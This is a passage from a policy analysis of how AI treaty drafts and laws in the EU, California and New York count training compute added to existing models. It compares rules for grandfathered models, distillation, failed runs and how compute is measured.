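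Most maintenance, however, seems to need far less than 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning on 800,000 examples would use about 3% of that, and it taught a model a new way of reasoning, which is much more than a repair. An owner can often supply recent facts without training by letting the model search for them. At the limit, a single run could put V3 through about 450 billion tokens, around a thirtieth of its original training, which is generous for an update. Safety training by RL may take more compute than fine-tuning, and Scher and colleagues don't estimate what upkeep requires, but the need for repairs doesn't by itself justify a limit this high.

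One argument for applying the limit per run is that, under a fixed lifetime total, an owner might use up the allowance in the first year and be unable to fix a dangerous fault in the tenth. Renewing the allowance regularly, or adding a separate one for repairs, would avoid this without permitting an unlimited number of runs.

The draft also lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, though either the United States or China can veto them. An exception can permit runs above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP will be approved. The article doesn't mention the 10^23 limit, but exceptions can probably cover runs above that limit too, since it would be odd if the body could permit a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP but not one of 2 × 10^23. A treaty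 should state this explicitly, because an owner might need an answer quickly to repair a widely used model.

Safety evaluation also differs from safety training. Evaluators mostly run a model, and train it only to find out what abilities somebody else could draw out of it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would have to qualify under "other activities". The weakness of medical exceptions is that training a general-purpose model to reason about difficult diagnoses may also make it better at reasoning about other things. Scher and colleagues want research to remain unrestricted when it serves a particular application and doesn't advance general abilities. This is easy to judge for a program that reads X-rays but harder for a general-purpose language model trained on medicine.

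### What the limit permits

The DeepSeek and Kimi cases give a rough idea of what an owner could do under the limit.

| Training of an existing model | Compute | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| V3, fine-tuned on R1's examples | 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP | needs no approval |
| R1-Zero's RL | about 2–7 × 10^22 FLOP | lawful with approval |
| V3.1's continued pretraining | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | forbidden as one run |
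| Kimi K2.5's continued pretraining | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | forbidden, even for a new model |

The limit is meant to prevent "large modifications", but it would have allowed one of the largest on public record, the RL that doubled V3's score in competition mathematics. It would have stopped the continued pretraining, where the return per FLOP is low. If answers averaged 8,800 tokens, 10^23 FLOP would be enough for roughly 20 to 25 million attempts by a model of V3's size, four or five times as many as R1-Zero made.

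This example has limited significance for two reasons. DeepSeek started from a base model that had never had RL for reasoning, whereas the best models of late 2026 have already had a lot, so the same compute would presumably improve them less. The limit is also small compared with what frontier companies now use. If a company used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as xAI reported for Grok 4, the RL for a model with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining would take a thousand times the permitted amount.

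A fixed limit is also stricter for larger models, since each token takes more compute. For a model with 290 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough for only about 3 million attempts of the same length. The limit would therefore restrict the owner of a very large exempt model more than the owner of an efficient mid-sized one. However, a stronger base model may need fewer attempts to make the same progress.

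### How better methods raise the value of a fixed allowance

The figures above describe methods from 2024 to early 2026. At the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much after three years as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP did at the start, which is close to the amount Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5's continued pretraining. At a tenfold annual rate, chosen only for illustration, the same gain would take about 17 months.

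MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft was published, and more than a year has already passed. Restrictions on later research can't undo what developers learn before then, so negotiators would have to choose a new number for the limit rather than copy the one in the draft.

The threefold figure comes mainly from pretraining, so it may be wrong for the training that matters most here. Better data and better RL algorithms can still help an owner who has to keep an old model's weights, but a better network design is of little use. Nobody has measured the annual improvement available to the owner of one fixed model. It could be lower than the general rate, or higher if RL methods are advancing especially fast.

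Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold on its own, which is about two years' progress at the usual rate. They worry most about a future invention that makes much better use of fine-tuning or of compute spent while running a model, because there might be little warning. Such an invention would be especially dangerous with grandfathered models, because a stock of very capable models would already exist and could be improved with little compute.

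Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, and he credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. His statement doesn't show how much a finished model would gain from another 10^23 FLOP. But if better methods can improve frontier models without much larger training runs, a limit that was cautious in 2025 won't stay cautious for long.

### Gains that need little or no training

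Some improvements use almost none of the allowance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better, and having it write several answers and choose one. It estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When a technique needed fine-tuning, that typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

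These were weaker models, and developers now build many of the techniques into ordinary training, so the same multipliers won't apply to a 2026 model. But the effect remains. In Moonshot's tests, Kimi K2.5 answered 31.5% of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam unaided and 51.8% with web search and other tools. The gain depended partly on training, because Moonshot had trained the model to use tools, but the owner of such a model can keep improving the tools without changing the weights. Running a model for longer also helps, as it did when DeepSeek generated many answers with R1-Zero and took the most common one.

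The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that leaves the parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues recognise the risk, giving the example of a new way of prompting that makes an old model much better at an important test. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models produced by declared training and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. But a lower limit on training wouldn't remove a gain from better prompting. Governments would have to control how people run models to do that, which is the intrusion Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid by acting early.

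### Restricting research and lowering the thresholds

Scher and colleagues don't expect a fixed limit to be enough. Article VIII restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the approved list, so an owner who secretly found a better RL algorithm couldn't lawfully use it in a large run. If the restrictions worked perfectly, training with 10^23 FLOP would achieve about as much in the tenth year as in the first.

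The list doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP. A new method efficient enough to work at that scale could escape it, though the research itself might still be illegal. The article's list covers training methods and chips, but the commentary would also prohibit research into better algorithms for running models. If the treaty is meant to stop progress in running models, Article VIII should state that.

Enforcement would rely heavily on tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and suggest interviews, whistleblower protection and monitoring of where former researchers work. When they wrote this, they thought existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. Companies now use AI for a growing part of their own research. An exempt model could help find methods for getting more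 out of its own allowance, and Scher and colleagues concede that checking what a running model does is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one.

A forecast from the AI Futures Project supports restricting research as well as compute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if research continued. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It comes from a model of one company's delay, so it can't be applied directly to a treaty, but it suggests that limiting large runs achieves little if research continues.

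If research gets past the restrictions anyway, the head of the technical body may lower the thresholds immediately when waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its only members, approves it. Either country can block approval. A government whose companies own the best exempt models would have an obvious reason to block a lower limit when it mattered most.

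Lower limits are also harder to enforce. A hundred H100-class chips need about 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 12 to reach 10^23, and anyone can download the weights of an open model to start from. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for training falls. They cite an Epoch AI project that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but located the buildings for only about 15% of them. That project used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do much better. Even so, a low limit on later training is harder to enforce against somebody with an open model and a few racks of chips than against a large company using monitored data centres.

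### Other proposals

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* have much less need for an exemption because their cap is higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that both would require official approval before training and licences for developers, but it lists no separate limit on later training of existing models for either. If *A Narrow Path* requires a licence only when a single run passes 10^25 FLOP, an owner could add a great deal of RL to an old model without one.

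Aguirre's technical appendix defines training compute to include everything that went into a model, including fine-tuning, data preparation and the compute of other models that generated the data. Added training would therefore count towards the same 10^27 FLOP limit as the original training. This closes the gap that the MIRI draft leaves for successive runs and generated text, but it requires records that developers may not have kept for older models. Developers also could not use further training to repair a model already at the cap unless the authority made an exception.

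Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, sets no permanent cap at a fixed number of FLOP. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and AI development then continues slowly and in the open. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with a temporary pause on all new training runs, probably enforced by checking that chips only run existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes, and companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

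During the pause, the allowance for later training would in effect be zero. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that inference-only verification aims to establish that monitored chips run only permitted models. Inspectors might repeat a sample of the computations and compare the results. A changed model would fail this test whether its owner had added 10^20 or 10^24 FLOP of training, so nobody would need to count training runs or argue about where one ends. Owners also couldn't repair the weights unless the parties approved each new version. They could, however, use the pause to generate and store answers to train on later.

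Plan A's summary mentions no separate limit for older models once training resumes. The plan would instead rely on openness, with each side able to see the other's research and object to it. That could work well against a company that steadily upgraded an exempt model, since its rivals would see each step. But they would have to agree on when the upgrades had gone too far, and the summary gives no figure for that. It is also arguably harder, as Lui notes, to check that training stays within agreed limits than to check that no training takes place.

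## How existing laws count compute added to a model

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, but none of them caps it. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold takes on duties such as assessing risks, publishing documents and reporting serious incidents. After that, the count no longer matters. An exemption from a cap needs a more demanding count, because inspectors would have to know how much compute an owner has added to a model that started above the limit. Even so, regulators have had to answer questions that treaty drafts mostly leave open, including whether to count the compute used to generate training text and when a retrained model becomes a new one.

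### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. From August 2026, the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

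The EU AI Act describes cumulative compute only briefly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to count it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Under the guidelines' general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

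| Use of compute | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's weights | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the provider discards | yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the provider merges in or starts from | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | no |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | no |
| Training reward models | no |
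| Evaluations, and research that only teaches the staff something | no |

Under the guidelines, a company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. By the same reasoning, the attempts a model generates during RL should count too, though the MIRI draft leaves this uncertain. The rule also seems to cover answers originally generated for customers if the provider later trains on them. A provider might object that it would have generated those answers anyway, and the guidelines don't address that case.

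The exclusion for public data exists because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text. The exclusion also gives a provider an odd way to lower its count, by publishing the data it has generated.

Excluding the teacher's training can determine whether a distilled model is covered. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example stays under the EU threshold even when the count includes the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training data, but adding the teacher's own training would raise the total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. One argument for the exclusion is that a teacher can train many students, and counting its training would add the same compute to each student's total. But the exclusion applies even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model, so the EU count for R1 would probably leave out the compute DeepSeek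 used for R1-Zero's RL.

In the Commission's view, a provider that expects to stay under 10^25 FLOP must track the model's total compute throughout its life and notify the Commission if later training takes it over the threshold. For example, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining would cross the threshold if its provider later used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for RL. A provider could argue that training after release does not count, because the Act's preamble describes the count as covering work done "prior to deployment".

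### When a retrained model is still the same model

The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pretraining run. Anything the provider later does to it counts as part of developing the same model, whether before or after release and however much compute it uses. The Commission chose this broad definition because providers develop models through many overlapping steps, including distillation and merging weights, which make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

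A different test applies when a company modifies another company's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified version if the change is significant, and the Commission's indicator of a significant change is that it used more than a third of the original training compute. A third is about 10^24 FLOP for V3 and about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, counting both rounds of pretraining. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

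A company that passes this test generally has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the company takes on the full set of duties. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

The Commission made the limit proportional so that it would treat models of all sizes alike, which the MIRI draft's fixed limit does not do. But a proportional limit also lets developers who trained bigger models before a cutoff add more compute.

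The guidelines give no experimental evidence for the one-third threshold, only an expectation that this much compute will change a model significantly. The threshold is a reasonable guess for continued pretraining, but it is far too high for RL if R1-Zero's gains took less than 3% of V3's compute, as the chip-hour estimate suggests. The guidelines also don't explain whether to add successive modifications together. If four unrelated companies each added 30% of the original compute in turn, the model's total compute would more than double without any company reaching the threshold.

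The law firm Orrick compared the guidelines with an earlier draft. According to its *EU Commission* (2025), the final version makes explicit that the one-third test applies only to outside companies, never to the original provider. The original provider, which knows the model best and probably has the most chips, can therefore retrain it without limit, and it will still count as the same model under the guidelines.

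The EU's definition of a model mostly works well in a law that imposes duties, because the duties continue to apply after every update and the provider can't avoid them by renaming the next version. In a treaty with an exemption, the same definition would keep the model exempt after every update, so drafters who borrowed it would need a separate limit on added compute.

### Old models and the August 2027 deadline

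The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, but providers that put a model on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. This small exemption raises the question of whether an old model keeps the later deadline after heavy retraining.

As the Commission reads the law, an old model that is retrained keeps its later deadline if the original provider did the retraining. Under the Commission's guidelines, the later deadline covers old models throughout their lifecycle, which includes everything the provider does after the first large pretraining run. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was available before August 2025, and V3.1 came out that month with about 6% more pretraining and new post-training. If V3 counts as having been on the EU market, V3.1 has the same deadline. An outside company that passed the one-third test would not get the later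 deadline, since its new version would enter the market after the rules had begun to apply.

Kimi K2.5 is harder to classify. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and later roughly doubled its training compute to make K2.5. Because Moonshot also provided K2, K2.5 looks like the same model, with the same deadline. But the Commission describes a large pretraining run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. A regulator could argue that a second run as big as the first fits that description and starts a new model. The guidelines set no size threshold for this.

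Whether a retrained model still counts as the old one matters little in the EU, because old models get a two-year delay and then have to comply like all the others. Providers don't have to retrain them to make up for past choices of data if that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, though they must disclose and justify the gap. A lasting exemption from a cap would give owners much more reason to insist that a retrained model is still the old one. The guidelines interpret the Act as it stood in July 2025, and any later amendment to the deadline would override theirs.

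### Executive Order 14110 and its successors

The United States set the first compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts.

The order was vague about later training. Pistillo and Villalobos thought it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Epoch AI describes the order as counting pretraining and post-training compute together, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. The difference had no practical effect at the time, since no known model had reached 10^26 operations by the end of 2024.

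California's legislature passed a more specific rule in 2024, Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Smaller changes would have produced only a "derivative" of the old one. This is the closest American precedent for a separate limit on training a model that is already over the threshold. But as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, the bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already covered. A developer could have started with a model trained on 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it past 10^26 without the bill applying.

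California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, counts compute that a developer adds after a model's original training run. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". A model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore becomes a frontier model when its developer adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, even if the developer spreads them over several years.

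The definition doesn't specify what makes a modification "material", and it doesn't mention synthetic data or the compute used by the teacher model in distillation. It is also unclear how the definition applies when one company retrains another's model, because it counts the original run but refers to changes made by "the developer". The law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether such laws apply to them.

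California's SB 53 has no special deadline for old models, but it requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A model that was already in use when the law took effect needs no such report until the developer substantially modifies it. Heavy retraining therefore brings the duty forward, which is the opposite of how the EU's deadline works.

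The law gives no figure for a substantial modification, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one. This approach can cover a small amount of RL that makes a model much more capable, which a threshold based on a percentage of compute would miss. However, it lets each company write its own test, which would be much harder to accept in a treaty between rival states.

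Frontier models may also be starting to fall below the 10^26 threshold. If Anthropic's published figure measures compute as the law does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 don't exceed the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can check.

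### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a rule that treated some distilled models as frontier models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train, or one distilled from such a model with more than $5 million worth of compute.

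The second route would have caught few students. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just enough to train a 100-billion-parameter student on 8 trillion tokens. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example would cost about $900,000, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student would cost only a few thousand dollars. The act counted only the cost of the final training run, so a student could have stayed under $5 million even if its teacher had to generate a huge amount of text for it.

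The definition of distillation was also narrow, covering only supervised learning that used a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A company could have argued that on-policy distillation is a form of RL and so outside the definition. A student as large as its teacher, like the copies DeepSeek trained while developing R1, clearly fell outside it. The clause also applied only if the teacher itself had taken more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train.

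Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the cost tests. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts compute in almost the same words as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

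A distilled model will therefore be a frontier model in New York only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The amendments removed a weak rule without adding another to cover a student that gets most of its ability from a much larger teacher. They also removed the act's closest thing to a prohibition, a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Large developers must still file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The new office that receives these statements can make rules, so it may be able to ask for more information about distillation without a new law.

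### The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15%

While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that fine-tuning should count towards its 10^26 threshold only when it exceeded 15% of the compute used to train the model. They wanted to ignore smaller amounts because so many people fine-tune models. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. For a model near the threshold, fine-tuning with 15% of the training compute would cost about $15 million, which only large organisations could afford.

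The proposal explicitly adds instalments of compute together, so an owner couldn't avoid it by splitting a training run. This is a clear advantage over the MIRI draft and the EU's one-third test.

Pistillo and Villalobos derived the 15% from the Chinchilla experiments. They estimated that the loss in those experiments varied randomly by about 1%, so an improvement would have to be about 2% before anyone could be 95% confident that it was real. They then assumed that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The compute needed for a 2% fall is:

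0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The derivation seems to contain a mistake. An exponent of about 0.15 describes how the avoidable part of the loss falls when a developer increases both the size of the model and the amount of text. It doesn't apply to the whole loss, most of which no amount of training can remove, or to a model whose size is fixed. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 15% more training would lower the loss of the 290-billion-parameter example model by about 0.002, or roughly 0.1%, which is well within the random variation. Even ten times the original compute would lower it by only about 1.4%, so by the proposal's own standard an owner could do that much training without a detectable change.

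Evidence from RL suggests that the threshold should be much lower than 15%. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, whose additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer, but training taught it to use that time. None of this training would have counted under the 15% rule. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that small amounts of fine-tuning can have large effects, and cite a training method that greatly improved a model's scores with 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute. They treated such cases as exceptions, which was easier to defend before R1.

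So 15% is far too low for detecting an improvement in loss and too high for detecting new abilities. No single percentage can work for both pretraining and RL when their gains per FLOP differ this much. The rule also allows a developer to train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 14%, and reach 1.08 × 10^26 without legally crossing the threshold.

As written, the proposal would not affect a model that started above the threshold, because the law would already cover it. A treaty could still use the 15% figure as an allowance for grandfathered models. V3's owner could then add about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times what the MIRI draft permits in one run and several times what all the RL for R1 appears to have used.

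### How accurately anyone can measure the total

All of these rules assume that developers can measure a model's compute and that somebody can check the result. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, asked outside experts to examine this assumption. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model and training. The paper gives their own views, not the Commission's.

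Developers can estimate the total in two ways. They can work from the model, with a formula such as 6ND, or they can work from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 50% of peak speed, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The share of peak speed actually achieved is the hardest number in the formula to check, especially for RL. A developer that reported 10% when the true figure was 20% would halve its count.

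Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, so that a regulator can investigate when they disagree. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could help expose secret training of a grandfathered model, although from outside it would be hard to distinguish from a better training method.

As a starting point, they would count all compute that directly contributes to changing a released model's weights, then list specific exclusions. They doubt that any definition will last, because developers update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one, and because each legal definition gives developers a reason to design training that complies with its wording but defeats its purpose. They say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

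One of those recommendations already looks dated. They advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Anthropic's later disclosure suggests that the higher threshold would have missed some models that advanced the frontier in 2026. But they also called for reviews twice a year, which would have given the EU a chance to correct the threshold.

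The EU lets providers estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. In most cases this is accurate enough to tell whether a model is above or below 10^25 FLOP, but it is much too imprecise to enforce a small allowance by comparing totals. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a 30% error is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, thirty times the 10^23 that the MIRI draft would let an owner add in one run. If the allowance were proportional to the original compute, an owner who overstated that compute by 30% would get an allowance 30% larger. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the compute used in each new run directly, and a treaty with a proportional limit would also need to set an agreed figure for each model's original compute at the cutoff.

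## Six counting rules applied to one model

Treaty drafts and laws are hard to compare because they set different thresholds for different purposes. The differences are easier to see when every rule is applied to the same model and plans. Suppose a model was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the cutoff, about as much as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The cap for new models is 10^24 FLOP, and some rules set a smaller limit of 10^23 FLOP for old models.

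The owner wants to give the model three RL runs of 8 × 10^22 FLOP each (2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in all), continue its pretraining with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and distil it into a new student model whose training would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

### What each rule permits

In the formulas below, K is the cap and L is the smaller limit. P is the compute the old model received before the cutoff, a is the compute of one later run, and A is the total compute of all later runs on that model. H is the total compute of all runs in a model's history, including the training of its teachers, and f is a fraction that the treaty sets.

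| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| General cap per run | a ≤ K | Each run on an old model has the same limit as a new model |
| Small limit per run | a ≤ L | Each run on an old model has a lower limit |
| Single allowance | A ≤ L | All runs since the cutoff share one limit |
| Lifetime total | P + A ≤ K | Compute from before the cutoff counts too |
| Fraction of original | A ≤ f × P | A bigger original model may receive more |
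| Whole ancestry | H ≤ K | Base models and teachers count too |

The MIRI draft sets a small limit per run, and Aguirre's definition of training compute works much like the lifetime total. The obvious values to test for the fraction are the European Commission's one third and the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. The student is a new model, so it has to stay under K whichever rule applies to its teacher.

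| Rule | Three RL runs | Continued pretraining | Distilled student | Most the owner can ever add to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General cap per run | yes | yes | yes | no limit |
| Small limit per run | yes | only if split into nine runs | yes | no limit |
| Single allowance | only the first | no | yes | 10^23 FLOP |
| Lifetime total | no | no | yes | nothing |
| Fraction, at one third | yes | yes | yes | 1.67 × 10^24 FLOP |
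| Fraction, at 15% | yes | no | yes | 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Whole ancestry | no | no | no | nothing |

The lifetime-total rule allows no further training of the old model, which had already used five times the cap. The fraction rule, set at one third, lets the owner add more compute than a newcomer may use to build an entire model.

A fraction rule also has to fix P at the cutoff. If owners could recalculate it after each round of training, the permitted amount would compound. Five rounds at 15% would double a model's total compute, and five rounds at one third would more than quadruple it.

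Every rule that permits any training of the old model permits at least one of the RL runs. That run uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than the highest estimate, based on DeepSeek's chip-hours, for the RL that produced R1-Zero. With these numbers, no rule allows repairs while excluding a change of that size. A single allowance of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would come closer, because for a model like DeepSeek-V3 it would cover fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples but very little RL.

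### Dalrymple's ancestry count

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, proposed the ancestry rule in 2023. It counts the compute for a planned training run and for everything that contributed to it, including the base model and any model that may have written some of the training text. If a developer fine-tunes model X to make Y, then fine-tunes Y to make Z, the compute for all three counts towards the limit for Z.

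This is the only one of the six rules that stops the student. The student's own training is under the cap, but adding its teacher's training brings the total to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Dalrymple would also count the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student and supplies probabilities for all of the student's training text, running it takes another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That alone exceeds the cap, so a rule that counted the teacher's generation but not its training would also stop this student. It wouldn't stop a student that only needed fine-tuning on a few billion tokens of the teacher's answers.

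An ancestry count needs a stopping point, and Dalrymple's is September 2021. A run needs no further accounting if it starts from random parameters and uses only data that provably existed before that month. Later text might have come from a language model, and nobody can reliably tell whether it did. Taken literally, the rule would require a developer who trains on a recent copy of the web to count every model whose output might be in it. A treaty could move the date to its own cutoff, but then developers could train on anything grandfathered models had written by that date without counting those models, and the models' owners could generate a large stock of text before the cutoff.

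Dalrymple's proposal also weights operations by the bit length of the numbers. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as 1 standard FLOP and one on 16-bit numbers as 1.2. If the owner's 9 × 10^23 operations of continued pretraining used 16-bit numbers, they would count as 1.08 × 10^24, which exceeds even the general cap.

He intended the limits to rise slightly every day, so that capabilities would not jump at the end of a pause. An expert board could lower them quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient. If the cap doubled every year, to take an arbitrary rate, it would pass 5 × 10^24 after about two years and four months. The owner could then train the old model again, up to the cap.

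### What belongs in the total

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed general principles for such counts. Developers would count all the resources they use on the way to the final system, except those that anyone can obtain for free and those used for work that only reduces risks to society. They could estimate what they cannot measure, but would have to file an itemised report justifying each estimate and exemption.

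They mainly target distillation. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 partly learned. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding each model's total to its descendants' totals would count the same pretraining twice. An ancestry count has to include each training run only once.

Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The same rule includes the compute a language model uses to write its attempts during RL, but not the compute used to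 write text that a developer could reuse for other models.

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher's own training | count | leave out |
| Generating reusable text | count | leave out |
| Abandoned branches | count | leave out |
| Training that only reduces risks | leave out | count |

Which operations a treaty counts can matter as much as which counting rule it chooses. When a developer trains on only a tenth of the text generated during RL, updating the weights takes about 23% of the run's operations. If only those operations counted, each of the owner's RL runs would count as about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and all three would fit easily within the single allowance.

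The standards for existing laws also allow omissions that would be far too large here. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's total training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The RL runs and the continued pretraining together use 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 19% of the old model's new total, so everything the owner wants to do to the model could go without detailed tracking. The exemption is sensible for checking whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, but it would make an allowance of 10^23 FLOP meaningless.

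The two papers disagree most sharply about safety work. Casper and colleagues want to exempt it so that a limit doesn't discourage it, but only with a rigorous justification that the work doesn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting a technique because of its purpose, since safety training often improves capabilities too. The exemption would matter a lot for an old model with a small allowance. If the owner could pass off two of the three RL runs as safety training, all three would be lawful under the single allowance. A separate, capped allowance for repairs seems safer, because it would limit how much compute the owner could mislabel.

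Casper and colleagues also recommend separate limits on compute and money, because developers can trade one for the other. Generating training text by machine is cheap but takes a lot of compute. An owner with only 10^23 FLOP to use might instead pay human experts to write excellent examples, which is expensive but takes no compute, and get much more from each FLOP. A spending limit would restrict this. Erben and colleagues are less keen on cost limits, partly because nobody has agreed on which costs to include, and partly because computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so the limit would need regular adjustment.

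### Failed runs

Training runs often fail. Suppose the owner's first RL run goes wrong after 6 × 10^22 FLOP and the owner deletes the result. If the failed run counts towards the single allowance, only 4 × 10^22 FLOP remains, which is too little to try again.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the failed run because it contributed nothing to the final weights. They regard such experiments as adding to general knowledge. But under this rule, the owner could start ten runs of 8 × 10^22 with different settings, keep the best and declare the other nine failures. The count would include only a tenth of the compute used, even though choosing the best of ten results improves the model and lessons from the failures would help with the next attempt. Casper and colleagues would count abandoned branches to prevent this gaming.

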